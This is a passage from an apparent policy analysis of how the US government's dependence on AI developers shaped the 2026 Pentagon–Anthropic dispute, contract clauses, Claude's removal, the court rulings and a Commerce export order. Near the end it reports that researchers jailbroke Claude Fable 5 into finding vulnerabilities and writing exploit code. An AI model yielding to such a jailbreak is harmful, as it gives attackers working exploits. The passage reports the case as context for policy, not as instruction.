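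Another part of the Act, which lets the government demand information, would probably be the most useful to a safety regulator. President Biden used it to require developers to report on how they trained models, the results of adversarial tests, and how they handled model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). That was a safety rule in the sense used here. Officials could learn from the reports that a model was dangerous, but a power to collect information does not by itself let them block a release. The requirement was also easy to undo because it rested on an executive order, which has since been rescinded. Congress must also renew the Act itself periodically, and as of February 2026 the latest extension ran only until that September.

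The government could go further and take over a company. The Constitution lets it seize private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that Anthropic's unusual structure could make this cheap. Under the company's plan for going public, one share gives a trust the power to appoint most of the board, and another gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on other matters. Neither share carries any claim on profits. The government might seize only these two shares and argue that it owed far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company hoped to go public.

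Porcaro thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. Shareholders would sue, a president who acted without Congress might lose in court, and judges might be sceptical of such a novel approach. Engineers could also leave. The state would still have the existing models, but it could not use seizure or the Defense Production Act to make researchers stay and build the next one.

### Playing one supplier against another

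A second supplier also makes it easier for a government to insist on its own terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. By late February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Rozenshtein observes that this left Anthropic isolated.

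Competition also lowers prices. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan, who suggests pressure from rivals may explain them.

It is less obvious why companies this large would compete hard for an agreement worth about a day's revenue. They may value the prestige or expect military spending to grow. They may also fear being the one developer out of favour with a government that controls exports and can impose sanctions. If fear is the motive, competition would magnify the government's other powers, but might give it little leverage without them.

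A regulator could use the same rivalry. If it required outside testing before a release and only one developer refused, that developer would lose customers to the others. The developers could avoid this by all refusing, but each would be tempted to give in, as the French insurers were, and agreeing to refuse might violate antitrust law. The tactic also works only if there are real substitutes for a developer that refuses, and the military had none for classified work.

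### Intervention by other means

The Trump administration describes its AI policy as deregulation, but Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, calls it a form of hyper-regulation that favours executive discretion over public accountability (*The mirage of AI deregulation*, 2026). She acknowledges that the administration has rescinded Biden-era safety policies and pressed allies to relax their rules. But it has also moved to override state AI laws, restricted trade and immigration, redirected research funding and taken stakes in private companies.

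The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began soon after the article appeared and fits its argument. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, call the threat to use the Defense Production Act probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. Axios points out that the Pentagon is also the largest technology buyer in the federal government, and that its contract requirements can become standard practice beyond the military.

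This is good evidence that a government can rely on AI firms without becoming passive, but weaker evidence about safety. Buying a stake in a company does not make the company test its models, and it gives the government an interest in the company's profits. Overriding state laws may remove existing safety rules.

### Can the government afford to carry out its threats?

The main objection to this view is that a threat works only if the government could bear the consequences of carrying it out. In the bargaining example above, a sanction that harmed the government as much as it harmed the firm would leave the split between them unchanged.

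In Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon threatened both to designate Anthropic a danger and expel it, and to compel its help as an essential supplier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed out that Anthropic could not be both and called the threats a negotiating tactic. Anthropic refused anyway. The administration then apparently dropped the threat to use the Defense Production Act and announced the designation, with a six-month transition in which the company would keep serving the military, according to Lawfare. The Pentagon would not have needed six months if it could easily have done without Claude. Its dependence made the sanction slower and harder to impose but did not prevent it.

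Using these powers against an AI firm can also harm others. Microsoft told a court that technology companies would have to change their products immediately, which could hamper soldiers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act against American companies in this way would destroy bipartisan support for the act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). After the export order in June, a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. If a government uses its powers often, they could end up affecting fewer sales.

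Dependence is less of an obstacle to enforcing rules that apply before a model's release. If a regulator holds back a new model until it passes a test, agencies can keep using the old one, while the developer cannot sell the new one to anyone. Dependence is a much greater obstacle when the regulator finds a serious flaw in a model that agencies already use, because enforcing the rule could mean switching off the government's own tools.

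## The case that government power gets used for the wrong ends

A government could win every dispute with its AI suppliers and still do little to make their models safe. On this view, a government that relies on AI firms uses its power to secure its own supply and to remove limits on what it can do with the models. Forcing a developer to drop its limits on military use takes power, but it does not make that developer test its next model more carefully.

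### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In a strategy memo issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts (Department of War, 2026). Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads this as covering technical limits as well as written ones. A vendor might sign an "any lawful use" contract and still supply a model that refuses certain requests or a filter that blocks them.

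The memo requires officials to have vendors' newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and to treat this as a primary criterion when they choose what to buy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a model behaves as intended. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible barriers.

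The Pentagon was clearly using its position as a customer to get faster delivery and fewer limits. It is less clear that dependence was the reason, since Hegseth cited a race with foreign adversaries to justify the hurry. He also told programme managers to design systems with easily swapped components, which would make the department less dependent on any one supplier.

### The clause for civilian agencies

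In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The draft would have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the vendor to retrain the system.

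The draft also included terms that a safety regulator might want. Vendors would have had to tell the agency within seven days if they weakened a model's safeguards, and agencies could have run their own safety tests at any time. But the draft made a vendor pay for removing its system only if the agency ended the contract over the "unbiased AI principles", not over weakened safeguards. Those principles required truthful answers and barred responses that favoured "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

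After companies objected, GSA dropped the broad licence in a June revision. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and only the model's commercially available features.

GSA then issued a final clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause overrides a vendor's terms of service where they conflict. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause keeps the seven-day notice and lets agencies suspend use of a model at any time. GSA has not set dates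 for the formal rulemaking.

The civilian clause is mixed evidence. GSA tried to remove vendors' limits and backed down when it met resistance. The notice and testing terms, though, show that a government can use its purchasing power for safety. But those terms protect only the agencies that buy. A developer can comply with all of them and still release an untested model to the public.

### Who interprets OpenAI's limits?

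OpenAI announced an agreement for classified systems hours after Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Anthropic had also refused to support the first two. The companies differed mainly over how a contract should express these limits and who should enforce them.

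Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and defines most of the limits by reference to existing law and policy. The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control in a given case, the clause imposes no limit. The Pentagon writes the department policy and also interprets it when using the model.

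OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. Tillipman replies that outsiders cannot judge how this works without the full agreement, and OpenAI has published only extracts. Even if the text of a policy stays fixed, officials can change how they interpret it.

On 2 March, OpenAI added that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

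Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could undo much of the ban. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the answer includes a detailed profile of an American who once phoned the suspect. OpenAI might call this domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could reply that nobody intended to monitor the American, and the Pentagon's interpretation would prevail until someone settled the dispute.

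OpenAI relies heavily on technical controls for this reason. It runs the models in the cloud, controls the filters and other safeguards around them, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. It argues that running the models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on the weapon itself. Tillipman agrees that such controls may be the most meaningful protection, because they can stop a forbidden use as it happens. But the contract extracts do not settle whether OpenAI may block a request that the Pentagon considers lawful.

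Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that they did not get to make operational decisions. He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", but he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. If Altman is right, the military's dependence on OpenAI could help keep OpenAI's safeguards in place, while a good substitute from a more compliant rival would weaken them.

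### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of setting limits "regulation by contract" and argues it is a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so OpenAI's limits do not apply to xAI. They may not even cover every military use of OpenAI's own models, because a contractor that builds one into its platform has a separate agreement with OpenAI that may set different terms.

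The public also has little say. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their agreement in a few days, and Altman later admitted it was rushed. The two sides amended it after users organised a boycott and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Public pressure improved the terms, but only because OpenAI had published some of them and the dispute was already well known.

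Vendors usually can't enforce limits on how an agency uses their AI until the agency has already broken them. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that objects to what an agency is doing generally has to keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules and give the vendor only the remedies it has negotiated. A vendor may be able to end the agreement, but that too would come after the misuse.

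Dependence may also lead the government to coerce a vendor by overriding its right to withdraw a model. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) similarly argues that contract negotiations settle some of the most important questions about how governments may use AI, because international agreements on AI are voluntary. Binding treaties, by contrast, cover nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research.

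Tillipman acknowledges that contracts are not the only limit on the military. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the laws on intelligence gathering apply regardless of what a vendor agrees to. But nobody has settled how they apply to many new uses of AI, and the executive branch usually interprets them first.

### From rulemaking to procurement

Goodwin and Salem give a reason to expect more policy of this kind as governments come to depend on AI. An agency buys a frontier model for its general intelligence, not for a fairly specific purpose as it would a tank, so it can give the model more and more work without making a new purchase or asking Congress. The terms of the original purchase then decide questions that a law or regulation might otherwise have settled.

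This also changes who makes the decisions. Career civil servants do much of the work of writing a regulation, while political appointees can more easily dominate a purchase. Goodwin and Salem worry about losing officials who can recognise illegal conduct and report it. They point out that a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the withholding of military aid to Ukraine during President Trump's first term, which led to his impeachment.

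Procurement usually gives the public less chance to comment than rulemaking does, but how much less depends on how an agency makes its purchasing rules. Hegseth simply issued his memo as an order, while GSA took two rounds of comments on its AI clause, held a public listening session, made major changes, and still acted within months.

Congress could also take back some of these decisions. Goodwin and Salem suggest that it could bar contractors from supplying AI systems that have autonomous weapons or mass surveillance capabilities, or make the Pentagon certify that it does not use AI for those purposes. Their precedent is Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorisation act, which restricted federal purchases from certain Chinese companies and left agencies to write the detailed rules. The Pentagon would probably be more opposed to a law limiting what it could do than to one limiting which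 suppliers the government could use.

### The libertarian objection

Libertarians also worry about how governments use their power over AI firms, but are more concerned about the firms' freedom. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that policymakers have been quick to restrain AI companies but have left few clear limits on the government's power to punish them. Londono considers this a threat to constitutionally protected speech.

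The final version of GSA's clause lets agencies test models for "unsolicited ideological content" but doesn't define the phrase. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the clause to reject a company because they dislike its model's answers, according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause leaves officials some room to pressure vendors, though less than the earlier drafts did. A developer might change its model's answers for all users to keep its federal customers.

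In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer objects to government ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly discussed taking stakes in some of them. Thierer argues that officials would then have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that competition and innovation would suffer. He prefers taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

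Thierer and Tillipman would probably disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both prefer general rules to deals with individual companies. The libertarian argument is therefore much stronger against punishing a supplier the government dislikes than against a testing requirement for all developers. The argument also doesn't require the government to depend on AI firms, because a government that had never bought an AI model could still punish a developer for its views.

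### The Pentagon's case against a vendor veto

The Pentagon replies that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use AI, within the law, and that a supplier should not be able to overrule them. Tsiporah Fried explains the reasoning in *Who Governs the Machine?*, published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

Terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "human in the loop" are vague, and deciding what they cover takes legal and political judgment. Fried argues that democracies normally leave such judgments to legislatures, courts and military authorities. If each vendor wrote its own limits, an operation might comply with one company's policy and violate another's, which could cause confusion in a crisis. Once the military relies on a model, a company that can suspend access gains influence over the operations that use it.

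This is a good argument against letting a company's executives decide what a democracy may do in war, but a weaker one for letting the Pentagon decide alone, because Hegseth is an appointed official and Congress has at least as strong a democratic claim to set the limits. A statute would also solve the problem of conflicting policies, because the same limits would apply whichever model the military used. Fried accepts that governments should not have unlimited discretion, and Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions.

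The need for reliable service also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, as Chatham House points out, and the Pentagon soon reached an agreement with OpenAI. But Hegseth also threatened to stop the Pentagon's other suppliers from doing business with Anthropic. That threat is hard to explain by the need for reliable service, because it extends the punishment to Anthropic's commercial customers.

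### Does a dispute over military use affect safety rules?

The dispute over "any lawful use" is, on its own, weak evidence that dependence leads to weak safety rules. Contract terms and safety rules are legally separate, so Congress could let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose and still require every developer to test its models. The dispute would be stronger evidence if the Pentagon had offered developers lighter regulation in exchange for accepting its demands, but neither Hegseth's memo nor the terms OpenAI published included such an offer.

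The two could still conflict. Suppose a safety rule required developers to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, wherever they offered their models. The filter might block legitimate research by military scientists who work on defences against such weapons, and the Pentagon would have reason to ask for an exemption. A narrow exemption would leave the rule intact for everyone else, but the public would lose protection if the Pentagon opposed the whole rule to avoid the inconvenience.

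The memo hints at which side the Pentagon would take. Officials who accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed when they buy a model may well put speed first again when Congress asks for their views on a bill. However, the 30-day deadline for new models starts at public release, so a rule requiring testing before release would not make the Pentagon miss it.

Other actions in 2026 fit the theory less well. Fried reports that, soon after the June export order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners while federal agencies evaluated its security. Fried also says that an executive order of 2 June requires American AI companies to give the government access to their newest models before release. These measures concern the models themselves and affect far more people than the Pentagon's contract terms do.

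Officials could use early access to a new AI model to find dangerous flaws, or to prepare their own agencies to use the model sooner. This access would protect the public only if developers had to fix the flaws that officials found.

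## Can a government leave a supplier? The removal of Claude in 2026

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that a government can stop using a model it has built its work around, but removing Claude took about seven months. During that time, other officials, including some inside the Pentagon, sought access to a newer Anthropic model.

### The only model on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had access, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, according to Judge Rita Lin's summary of the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

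Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, explains in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it sat on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon. It turned large amounts of raw information into a readable form. But the programs that used it included Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, so losing Claude could still affect operations.

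In January 2026, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, saw it as a sign that the company might cut off access. Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a request during the next operation. He took the problem to Hegseth, and said the Pentagon's leaders then realised they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

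Anthropic could not have switched Claude off. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once a customer had installed it. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have had to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would have tested before use. A more realistic worry was that Claude would refuse tasks. The federal appeals court in Washington noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users wanted, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The Pentagon might also have lost its contractual right to use Claude, or access to newer versions.

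Michael's discovery does not explain why the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift its limits. Officials first demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes in autumn 2025, months before the raid, during talks about adding it to GenAI.mil. The raid may have made them less willing to compromise, but the dispute would probably have happened without it.

### From the ultimatum to the removal order

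During the talks, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth was right that other vendors existed, but none of them, not even xAI, could take over the classified work that week.

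Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Trump also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during those six months. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the threat may have been unnecessary. But the threat suggests that the government expected to need Anthropic's help to make the switch.

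Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later, according to Lin, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the ban into contracts with defence companies. The deadline for removal was therefore the start of September.

The ban was narrower than Hegseth's post suggested. The Justice Department told Lin's court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The designation at issue there also did not stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for the military, though the Pentagon could forbid that separately. A company could therefore remove Claude from a product and still use it to write the product's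 code.

### Civilian agencies left within days

The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared AI service on the day of Trump's order, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked its staff from using it. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Claude too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to use it. An Anthropic partner that served the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model to keep its contract.

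Several agencies cut off access to Claude before they had worked out how losing it would affect them. On 2 March, as the health department was disabling Claude, it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it did not yet know how much it relied on Claude.

The speed of the removal shows that civilian agencies could keep operating without Claude, but they may still have lost something significant. Those agencies were free to use Claude again when Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The health department later planned a no-bid contract for Claude, which suggests that ChatGPT or Gemini would not have served its staff as well.

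### Why the estimates ran from minutes to 18 months

The military expected the removal to take much longer, but estimates from people who knew its systems varied widely, mostly because they covered different parts of the job.

Installing another model is the quick part of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that this step was simple, and the magazine estimated that it takes minutes. That estimate assumes the new model already has permission to run on the network.

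Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). He did not say when the move would finish.

The longest estimate was for security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months. Nothing in the Reuters report, carried by Air Force Times, suggests that either contractor was accounting for the defence secretary's wish to finish the work in six months. Kahn says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

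Staff also had to rebuild what they had made with Claude. Maven contained prompts and automated sequences of tasks that programmers had written with Claude Code, and one person familiar with the system told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Pentagon developers expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Staff in some offices went back to querying data by hand in Excel.

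Finally, users had to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model makes. Kahn points out that experienced users knew which of Claude's answers to double-check. They might keep looking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new model's. Those who had put the most effort into Claude were the most exposed to this risk, and the cost of their errors would not appear on any supplier's invoice.

Many of them did not want to switch. An IT contractor told Reuters that career technical staff hated the order because they had only recently persuaded the military's operators to use AI. The contractor also said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed replacing Claude while they were still building things with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle.

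This resistance is weaker evidence of dependence than it looks. Some people delayed because they thought Claude was better, but others expected the order not to last, and even an easy change is worth putting off if you expect to reverse it. Not everyone resisted. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

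### The government wanted Mythos anyway

On 7 April, a month into the removal, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it to only about 40 organisations. Two sources told Axios that one of these was the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). One of the sources said that other parts of the department were using it too. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

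Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos. Amodei discussed it on 17 April with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Lin cites news reports that the White House budget office had begun setting up rules for agencies' use of the model, and that NASA had started to deploy it. The Energy Department is responsible for protecting the electricity grid and the Treasury the financial system, and Mythos could help both find weaknesses before hackers did. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an administration official who claimed that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

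The demand for Mythos is better evidence of dependence than the slow removal of Claude. Another good model could learn to do most of what Claude did for the military, given time and money. But officials who disliked Anthropic still wanted Mythos because they thought the company's tools were the best available for national security. A government can spend months replacing one model and then want another from the same supplier.

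Anthropic briefed agencies before launching Mythos, gave some of them access, and devoted staff and computing to national security customers for free. It could have withheld the model to pressure the Pentagon until Hegseth lifted the designation, but it did not. Another administration official thought this cooperation was also a tactic, and accused the company of using fear of hacking to find "friendly ears in the government". If so, it won Anthropic some allies but did not change the Pentagon's policy.

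### How far the removal got

The Pentagon found new suppliers almost immediately. A week after the agreement with OpenAI, Michael said on a podcast that he needed "redundancy" and wanted Google as a supplier too, with every company on the same terms.

Getting the new models to work took longer. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). On 10 September, just after the deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

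The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The Pentagon had planned to remove them by the end of August but found Claude in too many systems to do so, according to an article on the Korean site iNews24 that relays the BBC's account (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). A few days later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

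By these accounts, the Pentagon took about seven months after the removal order to remove Claude and missed its target by about five weeks. That is far less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders thought certification alone could take. Either the usual process is faster than he believed or the Pentagon found ways to shorten it. It is unclear whether the NSA also gave up Mythos.

It is harder to tell what the government lost by switching. Sankar's company sells Maven, and Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so both had reason to say it had gone well. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. That contradicts what Reuters heard in the spring, though the models had improved since then.

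One official told Vincent anonymously that a task that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home, where the official pays for Claude. The official blamed the difference on GenAI.mil, which did not connect to other software or to email, so Claude would probably have been slower there too.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth's designation relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court, which is how it could win one case and lose the other within a month. A federal district court could hear the case about the older law, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect the military's most sensitive computer systems. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

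Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, but it argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found no evidence that the company would sabotage its own product. The law also requires the Pentagon to explain which milder measures it considered, and it had not done so. Nor had it given Anthropic a chance to respond before the penalties began.

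Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment. Some of the evidence came from the government's reliance on the company. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Officials later sought to work with Anthropic on Mythos, which Lin thought nobody would do with a company they suspected of sabotage. The government's dependence therefore made its sanction harder to defend in court.

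In the other case, dependence helped the government. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This argument against interfering with the military's choice of suppliers gets stronger as the military needs AI more.

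On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile actors in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that to manipulate something can mean to control it skilfully, without any bad motive. The ruling depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to the opinion as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

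Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deception, and warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a supply chain risk just by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. When any supplier openly puts a limit in its contract, the government can accept the limit or buy elsewhere. Under the ruling, the government can also treat the limit as a reason to exclude the supplier's products from other companies' military work.

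The two rulings interpret different laws, so both can stand, but they are harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon could keep Claude out under the 2018 law alone, so Michael could still call Anthropic a supply chain risk in September.

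Neither case is necessarily over. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence. The case was still open in mid-November. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again, because Lin made clear that it may choose any AI supplier.

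### Who had the leverage?

The Pentagon was able to leave Anthropic but never got the company to accept its terms. Hegseth's threats failed in February, when the military had no working replacement for Claude on classified networks. By October the military had several and no longer needed Anthropic's agreement.

A new contract does little for a government's bargaining power until the new model works. The Pentagon had signed agreements with xAI and OpenAI by the end of February, but it was still testing replacements in June. During those months, losing Claude would have been almost as disruptive as before the agreements. Anthropic's position was strongest then, but the company gained little because the government was willing to accept the disruption, even during a war.

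The Pentagon also had advantages that many governments would lack. Three American competitors had models nearly as good as Claude and were willing to supply them for classified work, and Anthropic cooperated with Claude's removal. A smaller country that relied on a single foreign developer might have no comparable replacement, and it could not threaten that developer with criminal penalties or a ban on dealing with American defence contractors.

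The dispute made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, since any developer can fall behind. The military has several models on its classified networks, so it should find the next supplier easier to replace, provided that staff do not build everything around one model again.

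The Pentagon could replace Claude because other developers had a commercial reason to accept terms that Anthropic refused. That dispute was not over a safety rule, however. If a law required every developer to test its models, the first company to comply would get no similar commercial reward.

The dispute would be more relevant to regulation if the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting it. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei listed Anthropic's support for AI regulation among the reasons the Pentagon disliked the company, along with its refusal to support Trump. The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the idea that Anthropic's views on regulation were behind the designation. But other developers saw the government try to cut a critic off from its customers, and they may be more careful about publicly supporting safety rules the administration opposes.

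## Will a dependent government act against its suppliers?

On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon was still replacing Claude, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The order came from a security concern about the models themselves, unlike the Pentagon's dispute with the company, so it is a better test of whether a government will restrain a supplier its own agencies use. The main federal measures that followed were voluntary, and several states sued.

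### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

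Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic the order, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

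The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

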